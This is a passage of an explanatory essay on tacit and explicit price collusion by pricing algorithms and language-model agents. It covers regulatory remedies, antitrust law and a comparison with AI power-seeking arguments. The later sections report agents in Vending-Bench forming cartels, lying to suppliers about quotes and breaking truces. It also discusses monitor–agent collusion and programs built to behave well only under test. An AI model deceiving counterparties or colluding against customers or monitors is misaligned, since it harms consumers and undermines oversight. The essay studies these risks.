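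When both people chose full delegation, they charged 4 in every round and earned 120 each. But only about a quarter of the pairs did this after the first game. When just one person delegated fully, that person earned 57 per round on average and the opponent earned 95. In about a third of these mixed pairs, the opponent used the cycle of undercutting at 3 and then charging 1, even though cooperating would have earned them more. Normann and colleagues think these opponents wanted to beat the other player, and the people they undercut had good reason not to delegate again.

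Recommendations failed when participants tried to end price wars early. After a price cut, the algorithm advised charging 1 until both players had done so in the same round, and then returning to 4. Participants often disliked the advice to charge 1, and charged more in 32 to 43 percent of the rounds in which they received it. Each time they did, they postponed the round in which both charged 1, so the algorithm kept recommending the low price, in one market for 21 rounds.

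The participants were volunteers in university laboratories who earned about 19 euros each. A manager with a year's profits at stake might be less willing to lose money just to beat a competitor. The experiment also let people watch the program and interfere with it. A firm that automated its pricing so that nobody had to watch it would be more like the pairs in which both participants delegated, which charged the monopoly price every time.

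## Can the high prices be prevented?

The simplest remedy would be to instruct the agents not to collude. GPT-4 agents charged quite different prices under two innocent-looking wordings of the same goal, so an explicit warning or ban might have an even larger effect. Other remedies include making high prices less profitable, changing the market, and checking sellers' records afterwards. Researchers have tested several of these remedies in simulations, mostly on a small scale.

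### Telling agents not to collude

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a written ban in Lin and colleagues' two-product market, where firms can avoid competing by each giving up one product. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs without any rules and 15 with the ban, for 90 runs per condition.

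The ban prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices. The firms were also told that someone might be monitoring their decisions, but there was no penalty for ignoring the ban. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4, according to how far specialization and market concentration exceeded their levels in the one-shot equilibrium. Half the runs without rules scored 4, compared with 44 percent of those with the ban, a difference that could easily be chance. The average score was nearly the same, 3.10 without rules and 3.02 with the ban. With the ban, it fell for Grok-4 Fast and rose for GPT-5 Mini.

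A warning had more effect in the pricing market. Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' two-firm experiment and tested three remedies, running each combination of remedy and wording seven times. The table gives average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods, with the price index in brackets.

| Remedy | Profit wording | Runs above the competitive price | Undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|---|
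| None | 1.730 (0.57) | 7 of 7 | 1.398 (−0.17) |
| Warning | 1.582 (0.24) | 6 of 7 | 1.453 (−0.04) |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 (0.08) | 3 of 7 | 1.432 (−0.09) |
| Random third seller | 1.325 (−0.37) | 0 of 7 | 1.290 (−0.57) |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalize sustained high prices. Under the profit wording, it more than halved the price index but left most runs above the competitive level. Under the undercutting wording, prices were already below that level without the warning, which seems to have raised them slightly, though with seven runs the rise may be due to chance. Perhaps a warning about "supra-competitive" prices leads agents to estimate the competitive price and move toward it from either side.

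The two experiments used different models, markets and measures, so it isn't clear why the warning did more than the ban. Either text would be easy to add to a prompt, but the firm that writes the prompt profits from leaving it out. A regulator relying on instructions would therefore have to check that firms use them.

### Making high prices unprofitable

Penalties give even a selfish agent a reason to compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the requirement as

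p × S ≥ collusive profit − competitive profit

where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty and *S* is what the penalty costs the firm. In the two-product market, perfect division earns each firm 1,800 per round instead of 1,444. A fine of 35 percent of profit costs 630, so it deters division only if it follows at least 57 percent of the time. If the fine takes the whole profit, 20 percent is enough.

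In another 90 runs, the researchers used a conventional program to enforce rules. It checked public market data for specialization, concentration and suspiciously similar behavior. It warned firms that kept showing these signs, then fined them 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and eventually suspended them from the market. Firms could regain good standing by diversifying for several rounds.

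Only 5.6 percent of these runs reached the most severe score, and the average score fell to 1.82, improving in all six pairs. However, the threat of a fine was often not enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

The result is less impressive than it looks because the program penalized much the same things that the researchers used to score collusion. Suppose each firm made 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. By the market's formulas, both prices would be 70, the monopoly price when firms divide the products perfectly, and each firm would earn 1,550. Yet the run would score zero for collusion, since both firms make both products in fairly even amounts. Total profits fell under the monitored rules, but the fines may explain part of that fall. The experiment shows that penalties can stop firms from dividing products between them,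 but showing how much customers gained would require comparing prices or consumer surplus.

Every round, the monitored firms also received a notice that described their status and advised them to diversify. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

Garra simulated a regulator that penalized high prices without telling the agents. The regulator calculated a probability of detection, which rose as average prices over the last 25 periods moved further above the competitive level. It multiplied this probability by each firm's accumulated overcharges, with older overcharges counting for less, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognized the regulator.

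By Garra's formulas, if two firms stayed at the monopoly price, the penalty would take about 0.163 of each firm's 0.337 profit per period, leaving each with less than the 0.223 it would earn by competing. But a smaller overcharge could still be profitable. If both firms held a price of about 1.65, each would keep about 0.269 after the penalty, a fifth more than under competition. The DeepSeek agents ended at 1.508, so they either didn't find this higher price or couldn't sustain it. Agents that coordinated better might do both, and the same penalty would then prevent only the largest overcharges.

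A real regulator would also struggle to calculate the penalty, because Garra's formulas require the exact competitive and monopoly prices.

### Adding a seller or redirecting customers

Garra's third remedy was to add a seller that picked a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period. Adding this seller lowers the competitive price for the two agents from 1.473 to 1.389, so it would reduce prices even if the agents had never colluded. The price index in the table accounts for this lower competitive price. The agents charged even less, 1.325, which was below their most profitable price. Customers therefore benefited partly from the agents' mistakes, which more capable agents might not make. The remedy also requires someone to run the new firm.

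An online marketplace can also try to prevent high prices through its control over which products customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices.

Such a rule makes undercutting more attractive, but it can also make retaliation harsher. Suppose a platform in the standard two-firm market shows only the cheaper product, or both if the prices are equal. When both firms charge the monopoly price, the best price cut earns a firm about 0.55 in that period, compared with 0.41 without the rule. In a price war, however, each firm wants to be the one shown, so they undercut each other down to cost and earn nothing instead of 0.223. The two effects almost cancel, so grim trigger still sustains the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least about 0.39, the same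 as without the rule.

Johnson and colleagues studied a more complex model than this example. They found in theory that steering customers can benefit those customers a great deal, even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with pricing algorithms, steering could benefit both customers and the platform, but sometimes only under rules that took past behavior into account and treated sellers unequally. These rules stopped the algorithms from sharing the profits by taking turns at attracting customers. In the example above, a platform could keep favoring the first firm to cut its price, so that the other could not punish it by matching the cut.

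Steering customers toward lower-priced sellers works only where a platform controls what customers see and wants lower prices, so it would do little to reduce prices at petrol stations. Changing which agents compete with each other also lowers prices in simulations, but nobody can assign real firms new competitors.

### Checking the price record

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that doesn't require access to a seller's program. It measures *regret*, the extra profit a seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others while its rivals' prices stayed the same:

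regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [π(σ(pₜ)) − π(pₜ)]

Here *T* is the number of periods, pₜ is the price the seller charged in period *t*, and π is the seller's profit in that period. The rule σ assigns each price a replacement, which may be the same price. The audit looks for the rule that would have added the most profit.

Take three periods in the standard market, with both firms charging the same price each time.

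| Period | Both firms' price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 1's profit at its best replacement price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.412 (at 1.66) |
| 2 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 (no change) |
| 3 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.412 (at 1.66) |

Firm 1 would have gained about 0.074 in each of the first and third periods by charging 1.66 instead of 1.925. Its regret is therefore 0.148 / 3, or about 0.05 per period. A real audit would use a much longer record and allow for a learning period, since Hartline and colleagues require only that regret shrink toward zero over time.

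The calculation ignores retaliation because it leaves the rival's prices unchanged. A firm can have high regret because it keeps its price high to avoid a price war, even if that is its most profitable strategy in the long run, or because it never discovered the benefits of a lower price. So the audit can flag high prices, but it doesn't show whether Q-learning agents punish price cuts. Hartline and colleagues accept that some sellers who fail the audit may not be colluding, but they consider the standard fair because known algorithms can meet it whatever their competitors do.

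The audit must check each price separately because sellers may have different information about customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller recognizes customers who are willing to pay little. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the price its rival always charges. The seller passes a simpler test, which checks whether one fixed price would have earned more overall. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it fails the stricter audit.

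Sellers can still pass the audit with high prices if the regulator doesn't know their costs, because the audit uses whichever plausible cost gives a seller the least regret. In the standard market, a unit costs 1 and the monopoly price is 1.925. If a unit cost about 1.53, charging 1.925 would be the best response to a rival charging the same, so two firms charging the monopoly price will pass if the regulator can't rule out that cost. Even if the regulator knows that a unit costs no more than 1.20, both firms can charge 1.65 without showing any regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) reports experiments in which a regulator who knew very little about a seller's costs could miss prices above the competitive level. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with sellers who ignore information that would have led them to charge less.

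The regulator also has to audit every seller. In the near-monopoly outcome that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, the firm using a no-regret learning algorithm would pass an audit. Its rival, which never reacts to anything, would fail because it could earn more by undercutting, so a regulator that audited only the first firm would find nothing wrong.

Finally, the audit needs an estimate of what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original version requires a seller's program to choose each available price with some probability and to record those probabilities. The 2025 refinement relaxes this requirement, so sellers don't have to keep trying prices they know are poor.

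Regulators could also inspect the reasoning that language-model agents write, but Lee and Park (2026) find in *Faithful yet Collusive* that monitoring this reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

### What competition law covers

Existing law generally doesn't prohibit the high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, requires an agreement between firms. As Hartline and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court in 1993 described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts may infer a conspiracy from circumstantial evidence, but they look for more than similar prices. The law allows tacit collusion partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could make a firm choose its prices without considering how its rivals might respond.

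Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. A concerted practice can be less formal than an agreement, but it still requires some coordination between firms. EU law otherwise allows a firm to adapt to what it sees its competitors doing.

If two firms separately tell their language models to maximize profit and their prices rise, the firms may not be breaking the law in either place, because they have neither agreed nor coordinated on anything. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) call this a possible "backdoor" to lawful collusion and ask economists, computer scientists and lawyers to help close it.

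Shared pricing software differs because the firms using it may have agreed to share information or follow its recommendations. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, discussed RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A civil settlement from November 2025 allows RealPage to use only rental data that is at least a year old, bars it from reporting rents for areas smaller than a state, and requires it to accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement restricts the flow of competitors' private data through a common program but doesn't ban pricing algorithms.

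Even when competitors share software, a case usually depends on whether they agreed with each other, not only with the software company. In 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a case against Yardi, another software company, to proceed on the theory that the alleged price fixing was illegal *per se*, meaning that the plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove its effects on the market. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel software, against Cendyn and Caesars, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. According to Mondaq's *Collusion By Code*, the Justice Department argued in March 2025 that the per se rule can apply to competitors who jointly use a common pricing algorithm, even if they don't always use it in the same way.

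Glad also considered a case in which the shared program is a language model, two competitors give it private data, and each understands that its data will influence the prices recommended to the other. He said that the antitrust analysis would begin with that understanding, and that using a model would not excuse the people who had relied on it. That theory would not apply to the experiment by Fish and colleagues, because the agents shared a model but no private data.

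Glad stressed that he was not announcing a theory for future charges. Courts have yet to test criminal law on pricing algorithms, according to *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman. A 2015 prosecution involving such algorithms ended in a plea deal, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rental software before choosing a civil case.

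State law may go further than federal law. According to an October 2025 headline on Mondaq, California passed broad limits on "common pricing algorithms". But a rule about shared algorithms is best suited to cases like RealPage. If two firms each train their own program and both programs learn to charge high prices, the firms may not have a common algorithm.

### Prohibiting certain pricing rules

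Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. Courts insist on evidence of an agreement partly because they can't see into a manager's mind, but investigators could read a program's code, or run it on invented market data to see how it responds to a price cut.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that either method would be reliable. Reading the code requires expensive experts and may expose trade secrets, and it is hard to predict how a neural network will behave from its code. Running the program can test only a small part of the situations that might arise, and the real market may differ from the test. A firm could also design its program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

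A law against reward-punishment schemes may also be hard to enforce, because researchers disagree about how to test whether Q-learning agents punish price cuts, even with full access to the agents' tables. The law would have to specify a test, and firms would then have a reason to find programs that pass it and still keep prices high. A prohibition would be easier to enforce against rules that people write deliberately, such as the resetting strategies that online sellers use to get rivals to raise their prices.

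Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring pricing algorithms to keep passing their regret audit instead. Regulators could then judge a program by its record in the real market, without identifying the rule behind its prices. They would still need good information about costs, and lawmakers would first have to create the requirement.

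## How far does the comparison with power-seeking extend?

Competition authorities care about high prices because they harm customers, but the pricing experiments also bear on a debate about advanced AI. Some researchers expect capable systems to seek resources and control regardless of their goals. An agent that keeps its rival's price up by threatening a price war can look like a small, early case of this. How well the comparison holds depends on exactly what the power-seeking argument claims.

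### Similar means to different goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that very different goals call for some of the same means. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any project, so a capable agent has a reason to seek them even if they are not part of its goal. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the example of an agent whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. Without any hostility toward people, the agent turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources, because these help with the proof and its goal gives it no reason to spare anyone.

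Critics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell think the worry comes from projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. Their setting is the one in which Q-learning provably works, with a single agent in a stable environment. They measure the power of a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

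power(s) = (1 − δ)/δ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

A goal here is a reward function, which gives each state *s* a reward R(s). V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and δ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into a per-period figure.

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, into a hall with three doors. Each door leads to a room where the agent stays forever, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Being switched off is worth 0.5 on average. An agent in the hall can choose the best of three rooms, which is worth 0.75 on average, so it has more power there.

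Four different rewards can be assigned to the four possible endings in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that contains a relabeled copy of another choice's outcomes, and the two sets don't overlap, then the first choice is optimal for at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown usually has no exits, so most reward functions favor avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favor keeping the player alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

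Turner and colleagues note that their theorem covers only optimal behavior in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas real tasks are often only partly observable and learned behavior is rarely optimal. They also note that designers don't pick reward functions at random. In one of their examples, the move that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random goals. They conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking takes power away from other agents. This gap matters for pricing because all the harm there falls on others.

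### Where the two subjects meet

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call markets the quintessential case of unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and point out that such systems can collude without their developers intending it, because collusion is profitable. They cite the 2020 Q-learning experiment, among other work, for the claim that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous goals or capabilities that no single member has. Elsewhere they list power-seeking among the goals that might emerge in a group of advanced agents, even if it would not be useful to any one of them.

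Hammond and colleagues don't present high prices as power-seeking. They describe the discussion of emergent goals as quite speculative, and they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI systems. A direct comparison therefore has to combine two literatures that mostly address different questions.

The best case for the comparison starts with the agents' limited instructions. Fish and colleagues asked theirs only to pursue long-run profit. High prices served that goal at the expense of customers, whose interests it left out. Minsky's imaginary agent harms people in the same way, by pursuing a harmless-sounding goal through means that nobody specified. High prices have also appeared with Q-tables, bandit algorithms and language models, so they can't all be due to a quirk of one program.

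Retaliation would give a firm something closer to control over its rival. In the standard two-firm market, a firm facing a grim-trigger rival can expect about 6.75 in discounted profit if it keeps the monopoly price and 4.65 if it cuts. The difference of 2.10 gives the firm a good reason to price as the rival would like. Hammond and colleagues note that the ability to make commitments generally empowers an agent that uses it carefully, and also makes threats credible.

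This part of the case depends on evidence that agents punish price cuts, which is disputed for Q-learning agents and thin for language models. If two agents hold a high price because neither has learned that a cut would be profitable, neither controls the other. Where agents do punish cuts, the punishment is mutual, so each firm gains influence over its rival's price but loses some freedom to set its own.

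### Whose goal, and whose loss

A pricing agent that charges too much does not defy anyone who gave it instructions. Its owner earns 0.337 per period at the monopoly price instead of 0.223, and can still change the prompt or switch the program off. By contrast, Turner and colleagues infer from their theorem that the agents it describes would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

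Minsky's agent, like the pricing agents, does what its designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. In both cases, the goal leaves out people whom the agent's actions affect. But companies had that problem long before they had pricing software, and people in laboratory markets also learn to charge more than the competitive price when they are paid according to their profits. Minsky's agent harms everyone, including the people who built it, and nothing in the pricing experiments corresponds to that.

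The gain from high prices also depends on the rival's price. By the market's formulas, a firm that charges 1.925 while its rival stays at 1.473 earns 0.118, about half its competitive profit, and the rival's profit rises to 0.368. An agent that seizes computing power doesn't need a competitor to do the same. Most of the pricing agents in these experiments could not have raised their profits alone, though there are exceptions, such as the firm that never reacts to anything and profits from how its rival's algorithm learns.

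The pair of agents might be seeking power as a group. Hammond and colleagues suggest ascribing a goal to a group only when this helps predict the group's behavior. The goal "maximize joint profit" predicts the behavior of two Q-learning agents fairly well, since the pairs captured 70 to 90 percent of the available gain. It predicts less well when one firm has lower costs, because the agents then favored the less efficient firm and lost some joint profit. The apparent goal also mostly disappears when trained agents change partners.

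The pricing experiments may be more relevant to the risk of collusion between an AI system and its monitor than to power-seeking. As Hammond and colleagues explain, many proposals for controlling advanced AI have one system check another, which works only if the two don't cooperate. In the pricing markets, copies of the same model reached an outcome that benefited them both and harmed a third party, without exchanging a message. A monitor and the system it monitors could do something similar, but wouldn't necessarily. Pricing agents interact for hundreds of periods and see what their prices earned after each one. A monitor would lack this feedback if it never learned whether leniency had benefited it.

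### Goals other than profit

Unlike power, which is supposed to help with most goals, a high price helps with only some. An agent rewarded for units sold, for example, would sell the most at the lowest available price, whatever its rival charged. Two such agents would each sell about 0.48 units per period at the bottom of the 2020 price list, compared with 0.36 at the monopoly price. If agents were rewarded for their share of total sales, one firm's gain would be the other's loss, and they would have nothing to gain by colluding. High prices have appeared with many kinds of learner, but nearly always with the same goal, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is about many goals.

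Turner and colleagues' definition allows a rough count of the lasting outcomes each choice leaves open. Suppose a firm with 15 possible prices faces a grim-trigger rival, and neither has cut its price yet. If the firm cuts, the rival charges the competitive price forever and the firm can settle at any of its 15 prices, so it has 15 lasting outcomes. If it holds the monopoly price, it can still cut later, so it keeps those 15 outcomes available along with a sixteenth, in which both firms keep charging the monopoly price.

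Holding the price keeps an option open, as power-seeking moves do. But with random rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor close to 1, a price cut lowers the firm's power only slightly, from 16/17 (0.941) to 15/16 (0.938). Under these random goals, staying at the monopoly price forever is the best plan only one time in 16. If the rival forgives price cuts, the difference in power is even smaller, because a price war then doesn't permanently remove any options.

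The comparison has some support because profit, unlike a high price, helps with most goals: money buys computing power, labor and influence. In the pricing experiments, however, profit is only a number in the agent's table or prompt, and the agent cannot spend it. If anyone gains power in Turner and colleagues' sense, it is the firm's owner. The comparison would be much closer if the agent kept the earnings and decided how to use them.

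### Planning and better optimizers

Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns the best behavior, whatever method an agent uses to arrive at it. The theorem would therefore cover a Q-learning agent whose table had perfectly correct entries, even though such an agent looks up its price without working out what will happen next and so seems unlike one that gathers resources for later use.

The tables in the pricing experiments are far from perfect. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best plan against a fixed partner beat the agent's usual behavior by 17.5 percent on average. Turner and colleagues also define power for limited agents, using the best policy the agent knows for each goal rather than the best possible policy. By that measure, a profitable sequence of prices that a Q-learning agent has never found adds nothing to its power.

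The 17.5 percent figure also complicates the comparison with power-seeking. If better optimization brings more power-seeking, and high prices are a form of it, better optimizers should charge more. But an agent that found the best plan against a partner whose strategy was fixed would break the existing arrangement, usually starting with a price cut. In the experiments, better learning has sometimes raised prices and sometimes lowered them, and more capable language models have shown no clear tendency to charge more than weaker ones. Price levels are therefore a poor measure of how far the power-seeking argument is right. The argument could still hold, because two strong optimizers that adapt to each other might sustain high prices more reliably than two weak ones.

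An agent whose only output is a price cannot hoard resources or resist being switched off, so it would be just as wrong to be reassured that no pricing agent has done either. To find out what agents would do with more options, researchers would have to test agents that have them.

### Agents that can write to each other

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a language model manages a vending machine business for a year. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized press reports, the model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and transfer money. Human pseudonyms hide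 which model is which, but not that the rivals are AI systems.

The instructions are much less neutral than those in the pricing experiments. BusinessDay reports that the single-player version told Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance after one year. The Arena's instructions add a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*, which quotes them from the testing of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. An agent that protects itself under these instructions may only be following them. Agents are also scored on money, so accumulating it isn't evidence that they seek resources regardless of their goal.

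Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel in the Arena. Inc. reports that its rivals ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to the fan site Claude World, the agreed prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and all three rivals accepted. Futurism also reports that water rose to $3, and quotes the model: "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also deceived its suppliers. Andon Labs says it made up the lower quotes it cited from other distributors, and Claude World says it got a 40 percent discount by posing as a loyal, exclusive customer while ordering from other suppliers.

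This is explicit collusion, so it provides little evidence about whether agents that can't communicate collude tacitly. But it shows that a model with a profit target and an email account may set up a cartel without anyone suggesting it.

The cartels were often short-lived. In July 2026, Andon Labs put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and, once the others had agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. The cut cost Sol one cent of a 65-cent margin and made it the cheapest seller. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the OpenAI model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Sol finished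 with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that appears to be its average score when playing alone.)

These broken truces support the suspicion that a strong optimizer may undercut its rivals instead of colluding with them. Messages made undercutting easier, because an agent could persuade its rivals to raise their prices and then take their customers. In the markets without messages, an agent could invite a rival to charge more only by raising its own price, and it lost sales for as long as the rival did not follow.

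TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved toward similar schemes, including proposals to split up products or set minimum prices. Ignorance of the law therefore doesn't explain these proposals. Across six Arena runs, it paid customers only $8.54. According to TechFeed, five days before the press reported these results, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both the claim and the results could be accurate, since a rate measured across many ordinary tasks may not predict what a model does when it is scored on its bank balance.

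### Supplying a rival

Agents in the Arena can also trade goods with each other, so one could become a rival's supplier and use that position to influence the rival's prices. An agent that can only set prices doesn't have this kind of control.

This differs from the threat of a price war because the agent can punish a rival without lowering its own retail price. In an invented example, a rival can buy water for $1.50 a bottle from an ordinary supplier, or for $1.30 from a competing agent on condition that it sells at $2.50 or more. If the rival breaks the condition, the agent stops offering the discount, and the rival pays 20 cents more for every bottle from then on. If the rival has no other supplier, the agent can threaten to put it out of business.

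Seeking control over a competitor's supplies would be much closer to power-seeking than charging a high price is, because that control could help an agent that wanted to sell the most drinks as well as one that wanted the most money. But an agent that tried this in the Arena would be pursuing profit in a game that rewards nothing else. It could also have learned the idea from business writing in its training data, since ambitious human managers use similar tactics. So even a clear case in the Arena would not show whether models pursue control under most goals.

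### Does control increase with capability?

Andon Labs has tested enough models to allow a rough comparison. It found what it calls deceptive and power-seeking behavior in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Their successor, Opus 4.8, still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models, and the company found no instances of the deceptive or power-seeking behavior. It also scored lower (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, behaved more like the earlier ones. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about having a lower quote, and that it was the only one to initiate price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In Andon Labs' other internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

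That difference is large, but with so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test). Part of it may also reflect email volume, since Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's after accounting for the total.

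If misconduct raises scores in these simulations, training a model to score higher might encourage it. Opus 4.8's lower scores fit this idea, but they could have many other causes. A counterexample comes from an interested party, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026).

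Earlier models had a different weakness, a tendency to put pleasing customers before making a profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes this tendency in language models that ran seven real vending machines for more than 500 human users. The change since then can't be attributed to capability alone, because real customers who talk to an agent differ from simulated ones, and the Arena's instructions strongly emphasize profit.

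Comparing models that all have the same goal can't show whether control is useful for a wide range of goals. A direct test of instrumental convergence would keep the Arena as it is but change the agents' goals. Some might aim to serve as many customers as possible, others to sell out of stock by a certain day or to keep prices steady. None would face a shutdown threat, and money left over at the end would have no value to them. If agents with such different goals tried to make their rivals depend on them, and did so more often after further training or in more capable models, that would be evidence for the power-seeking argument. If only profit-seeking agents did so, the behavior would look more like ordinary business strategy.
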